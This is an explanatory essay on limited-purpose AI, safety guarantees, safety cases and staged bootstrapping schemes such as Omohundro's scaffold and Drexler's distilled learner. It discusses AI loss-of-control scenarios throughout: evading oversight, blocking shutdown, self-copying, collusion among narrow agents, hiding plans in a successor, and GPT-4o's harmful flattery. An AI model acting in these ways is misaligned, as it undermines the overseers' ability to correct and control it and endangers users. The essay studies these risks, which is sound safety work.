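# Limited-purpose AI and partial risk reduction without full safety guarantees

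## Limited-purpose AI, safety guarantees and risk reduction: the basic ideas

Limited-purpose AI, sometimes called bounded AI, is AI whose developers deliberately restrict what it covers, what it knows, what it may do, or whether it pursues goals at all. Examples include a program that only predicts the shapes of proteins, and a chatbot that answers questions about a company's products and has no connection to the internet. Some researchers think the safest course is to build only systems like these. Others see them as a step toward stronger systems, which limited AI might help people build with less danger. Both proposals depend on what anyone can know about the safety of an AI system. Researchers disagree about whether a powerful system can be proved safe, and about what to do if it can't.

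Proof is hard partly because of how developers make these systems. Ordinary software is a list of instructions that a programmer wrote. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) describes modern AI as mostly a neural network, which is an enormous set of numbers, called weights, that a training procedure adjusts repeatedly until the network scores well at some task. Nobody specifies the resulting behaviour in advance or can reliably work it out from the weights afterwards.

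### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Aguirre describes AI systems on three scales, though people often talk as if there were only one, from less to more "advanced". His three are autonomy, generality and intelligence. Autonomy is how far a system acts without a person's input or oversight. Generality is the breadth of its scope, including its capacity to take on new tasks. Intelligence, in this narrow sense, is competence at the tasks the system performs. He draws the three as overlapping circles and places artificial general intelligence (AGI) where all three overlap.

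*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) adopts the same diagram. Scientists from universities, AI companies and government institutes drew up this technical research agenda after a meeting in Singapore in April 2025 and revised it in 2026. Its contributors illustrate the dimensions with three examples. AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structure, is highly intelligent in one domain but has neither autonomy nor generality. A robotic lawn mower has considerable autonomy but little intelligence or generality. Both are easy to control. A hypothetical self-driving car that outperforms every human driver would combine autonomy with intelligence, but the contributors judge the risk of losing control of it to be negligible because it would be good only at driving.

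The Singapore Consensus holds that systems high on all three dimensions are the hardest to align with people's intentions or to control. It gives little argument for this, but the reasoning is easy to reconstruct. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, an AI system would need a combination of abilities to escape control. It would have to carry out long plans, evade oversight and block people's attempts to regain control. A system that lacks any one of the three dimensions can't do all of this together. If it has no autonomy, it affects the world only through a person, who can decline to act. If it lacks generality, it may drive very well but have no model of its owners, computer networks or its off-switch. If it has little competence, its attempts fail and somebody notices.

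Generality also makes behaviour harder to foresee. Aguirre points out that a strong chess program plays moves no human could predict but does nothing except play chess. With a general system, the range of possible behaviour is uncertain too. OpenAI trained GPT-4, a 2023 language model, mainly to predict text, and it developed abilities that its trainers had neither predicted nor intended.

The three dimensions are defined separately but are less separate in practice. Aguirre concedes in *Engineering the future*, a later chapter of his essay, that increasing any one of them greatly tends to raise the others, and that a very general and capable system might be easy to make autonomous. He also notes that driving is only nominally a narrow task, because a car needs extensive knowledge of the world to be reliable enough for the road. This weakens the Singapore example somewhat, since the car that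 outdrives everyone may be less narrow than it looks.

Even AlphaFold's status as a narrow system is open to dispute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* classes AlphaFold 3, a later version, as general-purpose because models of this kind can adapt to several tasks, such as predicting where small molecules will bind or designing certain peptides. Whether a system counts as narrow therefore depends on how broadly one defines its domain. The disagreement matters little for control, because all those tasks lie within molecular biology and skill at them gives a system no means of deceiving an overseer.

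### Ways to limit a system

The most familiar restriction is on domain. Developers build narrow AI, in the usual sense, by training a system for one task or a small family of tasks. The system needs retraining before it can do anything else. Developers can also start from a broad model and use distillation to transfer only its skill in one field to a smaller model.

A restriction on knowledge leaves the system broad but limits what it knows about certain subjects. Developers can remove dangerous material from the training data, or use "unlearning", further training meant to suppress what a finished model has learned. The result might be a chatbot that discusses history, tax and cooking but is of little use to someone trying to make a pathogen more dangerous.

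Other restrictions limit what a system may do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes a system's access, the channels through which it can affect the world (such as an internet connection), from its permissions, the actions it is authorized to take (such as running code or moving money). Developers restrict both by sandboxing the system, which means confining it to an environment from which it cannot directly affect anything outside.

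Another kind of limit applies to a system's pursuit of goals. Aguirre describes a spectrum from passive systems, which supply information and leave any action to the user, to autonomous agents, which choose and carry out actions over many steps. A system may pursue the goal it was trained on, as when a Go program tries to win, or a goal supplied by the user, as with a chatbot. A goal may also arise within the system, with only an indirect connection to its training. Proposed non-agentic AI systems would estimate or explain without trying to bring anything about, which is meant to exclude goals of this last kind. Tool AI is a looser term for AI that informs or assists people but leaves the decisions to them.

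These last two restrictions are separate, though easily confused. An agent in a sandbox has few means of acting, but its outputs may still serve a goal that nobody intended, whereas a pure predictor with an internet connection has the means to act but no goal. The sandbox protects people only as long as it contains the agent, while the predictor's safety depends on its having no goals, which is difficult to check from outside.

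The Singapore Consensus adds a direct cap on competence, under which a system is no more capable than its task requires. Many tasks do not need the strongest model available. The cap reduces the benefits more in fields such as medical research, where a system is useful because it is highly capable.

### The model and the system around it

All these limits can apply to either a model or a system. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a model is the program that turns inputs into outputs, today usually a trained neural network. A system is one or more models plus everything that makes them usable, such as the chat window, content filters, tools and monitoring. For example, removing virology from the training data changes the model, while withholding internet access changes only the system.

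The difference matters because one model can be used in very different systems. A language model behind a customer-service page has almost no opportunity to copy itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that the same model, if it controls cloud computing accounts, has access to the resources that copying would require. Developers also add scaffolding, software that connects a model to tools or to further copies of itself so that one instance can check another's work. Aguirre notes that this can raise a system's abilities dramatically. A developer who finds the bare model limited in tests has therefore learned rather little about the product.

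Several limited components can likewise form a system that is not limited. *Engineering the future* recommends building systems this way, from AI components and ordinary software that are not close to AGI individually but are highly general and capable together, with people able to follow what passes between them. Anyone who certifies components one at a time can therefore miss capabilities that only the whole system has.

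Limits on the system are quick to add and easy to adjust, but they last only as long as somebody enforces them. When a company publishes a model's weights, anyone who downloads them can run the model without the company's filters and monitoring. Limits within the model remain in the published weights, although a user with enough skill and data may be able to train the missing ability back in. System-level limits also have to withstand the model itself, so they must get stronger as models become more capable. Limits that contain a weak model may not contain one that is expert at finding flaws in software.

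### Misuse, accidents and loss of control

Whether a limit helps depends on the type of harm. In misuse, a person deliberately uses AI to do damage, as when criminals use a language model to write malicious code, and the system may be working exactly as designed. In an accident, nobody intends harm but the system fails, for example by inventing a fact or producing faulty code that somebody relies on. In loss of control, one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely difficult or impossible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* classes this as a malfunction, alongside ordinary accidents. It deserves separate treatment here because people can normally stop and repair a faulty system, but not one they have lost control of.

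The same report names three conditions for loss of control: the system has the capabilities to undermine control, it has a propensity to use them that way, and people have deployed it where it has the opportunity. Narrowing a system's domain targets the capabilities, removing its goals targets the propensity, and restricting its access and permissions targets the opportunity. Experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is. Some find human extinction plausible, while others think the necessary capabilities will never arrive or that monitoring would catch the problem in time.

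Narrowness gives much weaker protection against misuse. A specialised biological model with no autonomy could still help someone design a toxin. *Engineering the future* compares a chainsaw with a pet tiger to make the general point that a tool can be dangerous without having inclinations of its own. Tools also don't rule out what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls passive loss of control, in which people rely on AI so heavily for important decisions that they gradually lose control themselves. A system that only gives advice could contribute to that if everyone took the advice.

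### Guarantees, safety cases and partial reductions

*Engineering the future* defines a guarantee as a number for the probability of some event, together with "a reason to believe that number". This is more useful than the word "safe", which can mean either that nothing has gone wrong so far or that nothing can. An engineer who claims a one-in-a-million chance of failure without deriving it has given only the number. A long record of careful testing may be a reason for confidence, but it is not a guarantee until someone uses it to bound the probability of failure.

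A guarantee is a justified claim that P(H) ≤ ε, where H is a specified harm, over a stated period and in a stated use, and ε is some small number. Formal verification is the mathematical proof that a program satisfies a precise specification. The Singapore Consensus notes that this proof gives complete certainty only under specified assumptions, for example that the hardware works as described. If we call those assumptions A, the proof shows that P(H | A) = 0. Harm can then occur only if an assumption fails, so P(H) ≤ P(not A). If there is one chance in a thousand that some assumption is false, the tightest bound the proof supports is one in a thousand. That can still be a great gain, because a short list of assumptions may be far easier to check than the behaviour of a neural network.

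Engineers can already prove simple properties of fairly short programs. But the Singapore Consensus said in 2025 that existing methods could not give strong assurances about the behaviour of leading AI systems.

A safety case is a broader instrument: a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given operating environment. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on applying safety cases to advanced AI, repeats this standard definition and traces the method's formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Because the case covers a whole system in a particular use, a new tool or a new kind of customer can invalidate it. Engineers are supposed to maintain the case from the start of development until they retire the system.

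A safety case may contain a guarantee, but it may also rest on test results, monitoring or expert judgement. In other safety-critical fields, safety cases often include figures such as the mean time between failures. A safety case usually argues that the risk is acceptably low. People have to decide how much risk is acceptable and whether the argument is good enough.

Partial risk reduction lowers risk without guaranteeing safety. Risk is usually defined as the probability of a harm combined with its severity, so a measure that lowers one without raising the other reduces the risk, even if nobody can say how much remains. Suppose a filter stops nine in ten attempts to misuse a system and, for simplicity, that this cuts the chance of a disaster to a tenth of what it was. If that chance was somewhere between 1 in 10 and 1 in 10,000, it is now between 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000. The improvement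 is measurable, but nobody can say whether the remaining chance is below an agreed limit of, say, 1 in 10,000. Much current practice reduces risk in this way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that current techniques lower failure rates, but not to the level that many high-stakes uses require. It recommends defence in depth, which means layering several safeguards so that harm occurs only if all of them fail.

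### General agents, and three disputes

The leading systems of late 2026 are general, and they increasingly act as agents. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), published in November, describes a shift from generating information to executing tasks, using tools and working within larger systems. It attributes much of the recent gain in capability to combining models with tools and environments. It also locates risk in the tools a system uses and the organisations that rely on it, as well as in the model's output. In terms of the three dimensions, developers have been raising the autonomy of systems that were already general and competent.

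Proposals for limited-purpose AI would change that course, or at least add an alternative to it. Aguirre wants governments to bar the combination of all three traits at high levels and to encourage strong tools instead. Opponents can answer that limits will not hold, or that general systems will outperform limited ones and displace them. The case for limits depends partly on whether anyone can guarantee the safety of a powerful general system, which is also disputed. Such a guarantee would remove much of the reason for limits. Without one, limits look more attractive, although a claim that a system is securely limited needs justification as well. Researchers also disagree about whether to pursue reductions in risk that nobody can certify. Some consider any cut in the probability of a catastrophe a plain gain, while others fear that half-measures give companies enough confidence to release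 systems they would otherwise have held back.

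## The case for building strong tools and stopping short of general autonomous AI

Some researchers want developers to build only limited-purpose AI, either permanently or until somebody can show that general AI is safe. They want powerful systems for medicine, energy and science, and expect these to provide most of the benefits that companies promise from AGI. They disagree about what makes a system a tool and what, if anything, should end the halt on general AI.

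### Karnofsky's tool

The proposal goes back at least to 2012, when Holden Karnofsky explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he helped run, would not recommend donating to that institute. The Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wanted a theory of "Friendly" AI. It pictured a general AI that would act to maximize a utility function, a numerical measure of how good an outcome is, and it sought a function consistent with what people want. Karnofsky put the chance of disaster above 90%, even if a hundred of the best-qualified people had checked the proof that the system was safe. The proof might contain an error, or its formal definition of safety might be wrong, and nobody would have tested the system before releasing it. He offered tool AI as a way to avoid relying entirely on such a proof.

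His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes on distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can ignore it or change the settings. Karnofsky generalized this into two short programs, one for an agent and one for a tool. Both first calculate which action A would maximize some parameter P, given a fixed set of data D. The agent then carries out A, while the tool shows the user A, its likely consequences and other high-scoring actions. No step in the tool's program is an instruction to achieve a high P in the world, so he saw no reason to expect deception from it. It might still misread a question and rank a bad option first. If more data would help, it could recommend collecting them, and a person would decide whether to do so.

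A tool in this sense can be general. Karnofsky had in mind a "tool-AGI", competent in every field but with no autonomy. He distinguished it from the "oracle" that AI safety writers were then discussing, which was usually an agent with its own goals that people would confine and question. A tool would have no motive to escape. He did not rule out agents. Researchers could first use the tool to examine a proposed goal and test it by experiment before building an agent to pursue it.

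All this depends on programmers being able to separate the calculation from the execution. Karnofsky pointed out that practically all software of the time could run in tool mode, though he allowed that some routes to AGI, such as a black-box copy of a human mind, might rule it out. With today's neural networks, developers can withhold execution by giving a model no means of acting. But because no programmer wrote the calculation, they can't look up which parameter the network maximizes, or whether it maximizes one at all. Current chatbots do not offer the transparent view of a tool's reasoning that Karnofsky expected. Critics also expected tools to turn into agents, because a system that acts is often more useful than one that advises.

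### Where the line would run

Max Tegmark, a physicist who leads an AI safety research group at MIT, uses "tool AI" in *The Hopium Wars* (2024) to mean AI that people can control and that helps them accomplish specific goals. Under this definition, a self-driving car can be a tool even though it acts on its own. AGI does not currently qualify because nobody knows how to control it, but it would become a tool if someone learned how to.

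This definition requires that people can control a tool, so calling a system a tool proves nothing until someone has tested whether people can control it. Tegmark would give that job to national regulators, who already set standards for drugs and aircraft. He cites failure rates below one in a million per hour for jet engines and a meltdown risk below one in a million per year for nuclear reactors, and wants AGI developers to provide similar quantitative guarantees. Simple tools would face little or no regulation. The standard for AGI would apply before anyone built the system, as it does for biological research that could start a pandemic.

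Tegmark thinks governments would adopt such standards out of self-interest. His opponents favour an "entente", in which a coalition of democracies beats China to powerful AI and then shares the benefits with countries that cooperate. He answers that companies will probably build AGI before anyone learns to control it, and that a race would make both sides cut corners. The winner would then lose control of its own system and be no better off than the loser, so each country has reason to stop whatever the other does. This argument depends on the premise that the winner would lose control. As *The Hopium Wars* acknowledges, supporters of the entente agree that AI could take over but expect to keep control of theirs, and a government that shares their confidence would still think the race worth winning.

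Aguirre draws the line in more detail. Under his outermost limit, no model could use more than 10^27 arithmetic operations in training or 10^20 a second when it runs. Developers would have to report totals above 10^25 and 10^18 respectively. A distilled model's count would include the training of the larger model it learned from, so a company could not evade the cap by training an enormous general model and extracting a small tool from it. Large clusters of AI chips would need regular permission from a remote overseer to keep computing, and the overseer could stop a model by withholding that permission. Only a handful of companies make the chips, so Aguirre thinks governments could verify compliance without watching ordinary computer users.

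Below the cap, the rules depend on how many of the three traits are strong.

| Tier | Trigger | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weak in all three traits | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Possibly a safety case, depending on risk and use |
| 2 | Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | A safety case bounding the risk of major harm, and independent audits |
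| 3 | Strong in all three | Official approval of a safety and security plan | A safety case that guarantees a bounded risk, and features such as a permanent off-switch |
| 4 | Over either computing cap | Prohibited | Prohibited |

Strong intelligence means matching human experts at the tasks a system does best. Strong generality means a wide scope that includes tasks nobody specifically trained the system for. Strong autonomy means a system can carry out complex, multi-step tasks without much oversight, or someone could easily modify it to do so. By these thresholds GPT-4 is strong only in generality, so it belongs in tier 1 with AlphaFold. The third tier allows AGI only with a guarantee, and the Singapore Consensus acknowledged in 2025 that existing methods could not provide one for leading systems.

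When Aguirre wrote in March 2025, "stopping short" was still a fairly accurate description of his plan. The leading agents of late 2026 carry out long tasks in many fields, often at expert level, and would probably fall in his third tier. Governments that adopted his scheme now would have to withdraw existing products as well as prevent new ones. Aguirre warned that rolling back a system is exceedingly difficult once developers have deployed it and its level of capability has spread.

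A related weakness of the cap is that computation is only a proxy for capability. Aguirre cites a study of image recognition in which the computation needed for a given performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. At that rate, a system that takes 10^27 operations today would take about 10^25 in five years, a hundredth of the cap. An international agency could keep lowering the limit, but each reduction would bring more hardware and companies under supervision. Aguirre presents the cap as a way to gain time, and concedes that rules based on capability or risk may eventually have to replace it.

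He would also change liability law, which legislators could do sooner than set up a regulator. Developers of systems strong in all three traits would be liable for any harm, whether or not anyone proved them at fault, and executives could face personal liability for gross negligence. A company would face only ordinary fault-based liability if it made an approved safety case that its system was weak, narrow, passive or guaranteed safe, or showed that it used at most a tenth of the computation the caps allow. "Narrow" means that the developer designed and trained the system specifically for a fixed and quite limited set of tasks. "Passive" means that the system has very little ability to act or to complete complex tasks without direct human involvement, "even under modest modification", so a chatbot that a customer could turn into an agent by adding some software would not qualify as passive.

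The case for accepting these restrictions rests partly on how little society would lose. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre proposes giving physicists, chemists and medical researchers better tools instead of replacing them, and expects this to sacrifice surprisingly little. He admits that cures would take longer, which he considers a real drawback. But he argues that a society that waits can still build AGI once someone can guarantee its safety, while one that rushes and fails may not get a second chance. This is persuasive when benefits are only delayed, but weaker for people who would die before a cure arrives. It also assumes that everyone else waits.

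Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, wants developers to stop training models on all available data and instead train each system for a single problem, such as protein folding, as a tool for a person to use. Such a system could be far better than any human at its task. He told the podcast The Great Simplification (2026) that general superintelligence must be permanently banned, not just paused, because he believes nobody can control a system more capable than all of humanity. According to the University of Louisville's *Heading off catastrophe* (2025), he was then calling for a pause until developers had established controls and assured safety, "if that ever occurs". Unlike Tegmark and Aguirre, he no longer leaves room for evidence that would reopen the question.

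His positive case for narrow systems is that people can test them. Someone who builds a flight scheduler can list the ways it might go wrong, such as choosing a departure after the date the traveller needs to arrive, and check each one. Nobody can write such a list for a system that does original physics. This is a good reason to prefer the scheduler, but it supports predictable outputs more than narrowness. A model that only invents new molecules is narrow, and its designers still can't list everything it might propose.

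### Bounded AI

The proposals so far sort systems by broad traits, but the research group Convergence Analysis has tried to describe what one would have to establish about an individual system. In *Bounded AI might be viable*, published in early 2025, its researcher Mateusz asked what options remain if nobody manages to pause AI or learns to align arbitrarily strong systems in time. In his view, the danger comes from systems whose effects have no known upper limit and which people cannot interrupt. Developers might avoid this danger by building systems that have neither property but are still useful.

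An AI system can be represented as a point in a space with one dimension for each ability. Region U contains the systems capable enough to deliver a large part of the benefits people hope for from superintelligence, and region D contains those whose combination of abilities could lead to catastrophe. The goal of bounded AI is to build systems that are in U but not in D, an area Mateusz calls the Goldilocks zone. Because the danger depends on the combination, deep knowledge of biochemistry may be acceptable in a system that understands little about people or computers, but unacceptable in one that could also talk its way past its supervisors. Systems in the zone would therefore be strong in the abilities a job requires and deliberately weak in others.

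Nobody can locate a system in this space exactly, so near the boundary with D the proposal also requires that people be able to stop the system in time. This works if harmful effects become noticeable before they become unacceptable, and if someone who notices them can prevent further harm. A laboratory robot that starts to damage equipment probably meets both conditions, but a dangerous piece of information does not, because nobody can recall it once it is out.

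Each system then gets a four-part specification that states how far its effects can reach inside and outside its domain, and how people can interrupt those effects in each case. A system counts as bounded if the specification is enough to infer that deploying it will not cause unacceptable damage. This test applies to the whole system, including any software tools and human oversight. The limits should be tighter outside the domain because developers usually have less control there.

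One example in the post is a laboratory assistant that searches the scientific literature for possible drugs and tests them on cells or lab-grown miniature organs. Mateusz lists its safeguards without sorting them into the four entries, but they fit easily.

| | Limits on the effects | Ways to interrupt them |
|---|---|---|
| Inside drug research | The search favours compounds similar to ones that researchers have already tested | A trusted person, or an automated system that is not AI, checks each experiment before it runs |
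| Outside drug research | The assistant is poor at persuasion and lacks the computing skill to copy itself elsewhere | Long animal and human trials come before any wider use of a drug |

The method is harder to apply where useful and harmful abilities are nearly the same. Mateusz calls a domain high-risk if the abilities that do great good in it are hard to separate from those that could do unacceptable damage, and he thinks such domains are common. His examples include medical research, psychotherapy, self-driving cars and life-critical software. He also describes a programming agent that must be good at software engineering but unable to plant vulnerabilities deliberately. A programmer skilled enough to recognize and remove a vulnerability generally knows how to write one, so it is unclear what training could supply the first ability without the second. In practice, preventing planted vulnerabilities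 would depend on the other safeguards he proposes, such as extensive tests and formal guarantees.

Mateusz excludes domains where the possible harm is large and people's understanding is still very poor, because nobody could say whether the effects there were bounded. High risk alone does not exclude a domain. His example of an excluded domain is automated research on AI safety and alignment, though bounded systems could take on parts of that research if people could reliably oversee or verify the results. This is a substantial concession, because anyone who hopes to hand the alignment problem to AI would get help only with the parts people can check.

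Mateusz acknowledges that it is an open question whether the zone contains anything. His evidence that an AI can have some abilities without others comes mostly from the language models of the time. OpenAI's o1 could answer doctoral-level questions but could not play noughts and crosses perfectly, and it did worse than the older GPT-4o on some language tasks. Those models are now well behind the leading ones, and their gaps were accidents of training that a later model might not have. AlphaFold is better evidence, because its developers trained it for a particular kind of problem and it has already helped biologists a great deal. It shows that at least one system falls in the zone, but not that the zone extends to work like drug trials or software, where a system has to act.

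In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues are similarly guarded about systems that do act. They think developers might run narrow agents safely if limited capabilities kept the risk of losing control small enough. Developers could also confine an agent's actions to its field, so that a driving agent can only drive and a laboratory agent can only operate its apparatus. Some risk would remain, partly because several narrow systems might collude. To catch that, developers would need a specification for the group as well as one for each system.

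### Narrow systems that are dangerous in themselves

A system can stay within its domain and still help somebody cause a catastrophe. *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, argues that a malicious expert building a biological weapon would need a model with powerful biological capabilities, but not one that is also good at history or law. It applies the same reasoning to large-scale cyberattacks. Because progress has been uneven across fields, the article predicts that the first society-wide risks will come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre everywhere else.

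This argument is about what such systems could do, and the article cites no attack that used one. The actual harms it mentions are the damage to translators' job prospects and the extreme flattery of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which may have played a part in several suicides. Neither case tests the claim about narrow systems, because GPT-4o is a general-purpose model and machine translation has not created a risk of catastrophe. The objection holds even without a past disaster, as long as there is some field in which expert skill is dangerous in the wrong hands, which is plainly true of biology.

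Supporters of tool AI mostly accept this. *Keep the Future Human* gives the example of chemical weapons. At present, a person who wants to develop new ones has to fund a team of chemists and persuade them to do something obviously wrong. A capable AI system could provide the same skill without needing to be persuaded. Aguirre thinks improved versions of existing safeguards may be enough to prevent this while responsible companies control access. But users can probably remove the safeguards from a published model, so he wants strong restrictions on what developers may release. He answers "a clear...maybe" to the question of whether society can manage powerful tools at all.

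The usual reply to the objection is that misuse and loss of control are different problems. A tool that helps to make a weapon needs a person who wants the weapon. That person has to obtain materials, can be deterred by the threat of arrest, and may be caught. The tool does not resist being switched off or try to get around a new safeguard, although its user may. Governments have long experience with dangerous materials such as explosives, pathogens and nuclear material, but none with an opponent that plans better than they do. Transformer concedes part of this argument, since it accepts that loss of control depends on AGI.

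The reply does explain which institutions could deal with each danger, but it does not show that tools are less dangerous. An engineered pandemic could kill as many people if a terrorist started it as if an autonomous AI system did, and the deaths would be irreversible either way. Judging a narrow system therefore also requires asking what it is designed to do. Yampolskiy's advice implies this. On The Great Simplification, he gave a more general rule against creating anything capable of wiping out large numbers of people, and compared such work to experiments that make viruses more dangerous. Some single-purpose biological models might be narrow enough to meet his standard but still break this rule.

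Aguirre's scheme shows how easily a legal definition can overlook a dangerous system. An expert system for virology that only answers questions is strong in one trait, so the tiers would require nothing of its developers before training. Aguirre says in a footnote that such a system should probably go in a higher tier even if it is narrow and passive, but his conditions for escaping strict liability contain no matching exception. Read literally, they would let the virology system's developer claim the same relief as a chess program's developer, unless the agency reviewing the safety case objected.

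### What the 2025 statement exempts

The best-known public call for limits, the *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), does not define the AI tools it would leave unrestricted. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Aguirre co-founded and directs, released it in October 2025. Its signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done "safely and controllably", and strong public support. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* soon reported more than 50,000 signatories. The statement's short introduction says that innovative AI tools may bring unprecedented health and prosperity, and describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. One signatory, writing in Asia Times, draws the same contrast between such systems and "smarter tools".

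The Future of Life Institute's accompanying announcement, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, is a little more specific. It favours "controllable AI tools that solve specific problems" in fields such as health, energy and education. This comes close to combining Tegmark's test of control with Yampolskiy's preference for single problems, but it describes what the signatories would like to see built and sets no condition that a system must meet. The prohibition itself applies only to superintelligence.

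The brevity probably helped attract signatures from people who would not agree on a detailed scheme. It also makes the exemption very broad. The exemption covers protein-folding models and would cover the virology system, since neither outperforms people at most cognitive tasks. It would also cover a general agent that matched human experts in every field without significantly surpassing them. A company could build and sell that agent without breaching the prohibition the signatories asked for, whereas Aguirre's rules would keep it off the market until its developer could guarantee a limit on the harm it might do.

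## The case for using limited systems to build stronger ones safely

Some researchers propose building an AI system weak enough to trust, using it to help make a stronger one, and repeating the process, so that nobody has to attempt a powerful general AI in a single step. Karnofsky similarly suggested that a tool could be used to examine a proposed goal before anyone built an agent to pursue it. Scientist AI, a proposed system that predicts but does not act, could play a similar role. The main versions of the idea differ on what the weaker system should contribute and how much people need to prove along the way.

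### Omohundro's scaffold

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro wanted a proof at every stage. In *Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good*, Omohundro (2013) argued that military and economic pressures were driving rapid development of autonomous systems, and that designers would want them to act more or less rationally. A rational system tends to protect itself, acquire resources, copy itself and become more efficient, because these things help with almost any goal. He thought existing computer infrastructure would be vulnerable to such systems. A safer infrastructure would have to detect and stop dangerous systems, but building it would probably require powerful autonomous systems, which might be dangerous too.

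Omohundro's *The Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy is a positive way forward* (2013) models its approach on how ancient builders made stone arches. A half-built arch is unstable, so they put up a wooden form, laid the stones over it, and removed the wood once the arch could stand by itself. In Omohundro's strategy, a series of limited systems serves as the wooden form. Developers start with a very constrained system and prove that it is safe. They use it to model human values and systems of government, and to construct a proof that a more complex and less limited successor is also safe. Then they build the successor and repeat the process.

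The first proofs would cover simple properties, such as those Omohundro (2015) listed in *Formal Methods for AI Safety*: the system runs only on specified hardware, stays within its allotted resources, does not improve itself in uncontrolled ways and does not copy itself. He insisted on proof because people must be convinced that a system is safe before they deploy it. An AI that learned morality through reinforcement learning, which trains by reward, might be safe, but he could not see how anyone would become sure enough of it. Engineers had already used formal methods to verify processors, compilers and operating systems. Intel adopted them for its hardware after a faulty division circuit in its Pentium chip cost it $475 million.

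The early properties are relatively easy to state because they concern only the computer and its program. A later system that runs a hospital would need a specification covering injury, consent and deception. Omohundro acknowledged that this was harder and put off describing his approach to it. He and Tegmark later made a broader case for requiring proof.

Under this strategy, early systems would help with these later specifications by modelling human values, which seems to be its weakest point. A fairly small program can check every step of a proof, so people don't have to trust the system that found it, but no program can check a model of human values that way because there is no agreed statement of those values to compare it with. If the first system gets them slightly wrong, every successor might come with a valid proof that it satisfies the wrong specification.

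### The arithmetic of a chain

A new stage inherits more than a specification. It relies on the same proof checker and perhaps the same hardware, and people must still be able to stop it. Any of these can fail at a handover. If pᵢ is the probability that stage i preserves safety, given that all the earlier stages did, then the probability that a chain of n stages stays safe is

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ.

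Suppose a chain has ten stages, each 99% likely to preserve safety, and failures are independent. The probability that the whole chain is safe is then 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. With a hundred stages, it falls to about 37%. To keep the total risk of a ten-stage chain below one in a thousand, developers would have to keep the risk at each stage to about one in ten thousand.

If each of ten stages has a 1% chance of failing, the chain is at least 90% safe, whether or not the failures are independent. If one shared flaw causes all the failures, the chain is 99% safe. But a shared flaw, such as a mistake in the original specification, is hard to find by comparing one stage with the next, because both contain it.

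The assumption that every stage is equally safe is more doubtful, because later systems are more capable and their specifications are harder to write. Suppose the first stage has a 0.1% chance of failing and that chance doubles with each stage. The probability that the whole chain is safe is still 88% after seven stages, but it falls to about 28% after ten. A good record in the early stages would therefore be weak evidence that the later ones will be safe.

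Supporters can reasonably answer that a single leap might be worse. If a direct attempt at powerful AI had a 40% chance of failing, ten stages would be safer if each had less than about a 5% chance of failing. Smaller steps help when the risk of each step falls faster than its size, which is plausible if people understand small changes much better than large ones. Developers can also go back to an earlier system when they find a failure. If they catch nine failures in ten before building the next system, the undetected risk in the first example drops from 1% to 0.1% a stage, and the whole chain is about 99% safe. This works only if failures are noticeable and an earlier, sound version still exists.

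### Drexler's empty learner

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, made saved versions part of his plan and tried to avoid relying on proofs about a system's inner workings. In *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler (2015) deliberately assumed a difficult situation in which AI systems can already design better AI systems, their contents are opaque, competition ensures that people will use them, and nobody has solved the problem of controlling a superintelligent agent. He wanted interim measures that would give researchers more time and perhaps let people use superintelligent problem-solvers on the control problem itself.

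His central idea is to separate the ability to learn from what a system has learned. Infants can learn any language but are born without a word of vocabulary. Drexler would have a capable AI rewrite itself, or another AI, with a particular measure of success:

Improve(initial AI, initial AI, shortest description that passes the learning tests) → distilled AI.

The first argument is the system that does the rewriting, and the second is the system it rewrites. "MDL" stands for minimum description length, the size of the most compact description of the result. To pass the tests, the product must learn well from suitable lessons, but it needs little prior knowledge. Ordinary distillation transfers a skill, whereas this kind keeps the capacity to learn and drops the knowledge. Vocabulary, history and most of biology take up a lot of space and are easy to teach later, so the compression should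 remove them. It should also remove any plans for acting on the outside world, because specific plans need the same sort of detail. The compression can discard needlessly complicated structure without anyone having to understand it.

Developers then train copies of the empty learner on audited lessons in one field, such as proving theorems or designing hypersonic aircraft, and leave out language, politics and geophysics. Drexler calls this knowledge metering. A second round of compression can reduce each specialist to what its job requires, and may remove its ability to learn.

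Another control limits what a specialist retains. Under a checkpoint-and-restart policy, it begins every task from the same saved state, so it can't gradually assemble a picture of the world from the problems people give it. A looser policy would let it keep useful results in a standard form, such as theorems or circuit designs.

Narrow AI systems each solve only part of a problem, so Drexler proposes combining them. In his example of an engineering system, one component discusses requirements with the user in words and sketches, and another turns these into a formal physical description. Other components generate designs, test them in simulation, store the good ones in a catalogue, and explain the results to the user. The component that discusses requirements does no engineering, and the engineering components receive only technical descriptions.

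How much this achieves depends on what a very capable learner can work out from a little information. Drexler thought the limits would be clear in some fields, but extraordinarily hard to judge once a system had seen samples of everyday knowledge about the world. He also assumed that AI can improve AI before it becomes a dangerous agent, or that developers can return to a harmless early version and make the abilities develop in that order. Otherwise, the system doing the compression might hide its own plans in the product. It is also unclear how far the ability to learn can be separated from knowledge in today's language models, which acquire both from the same enormous body of text. Experiments on distilling and pruning models are relevant to that question.

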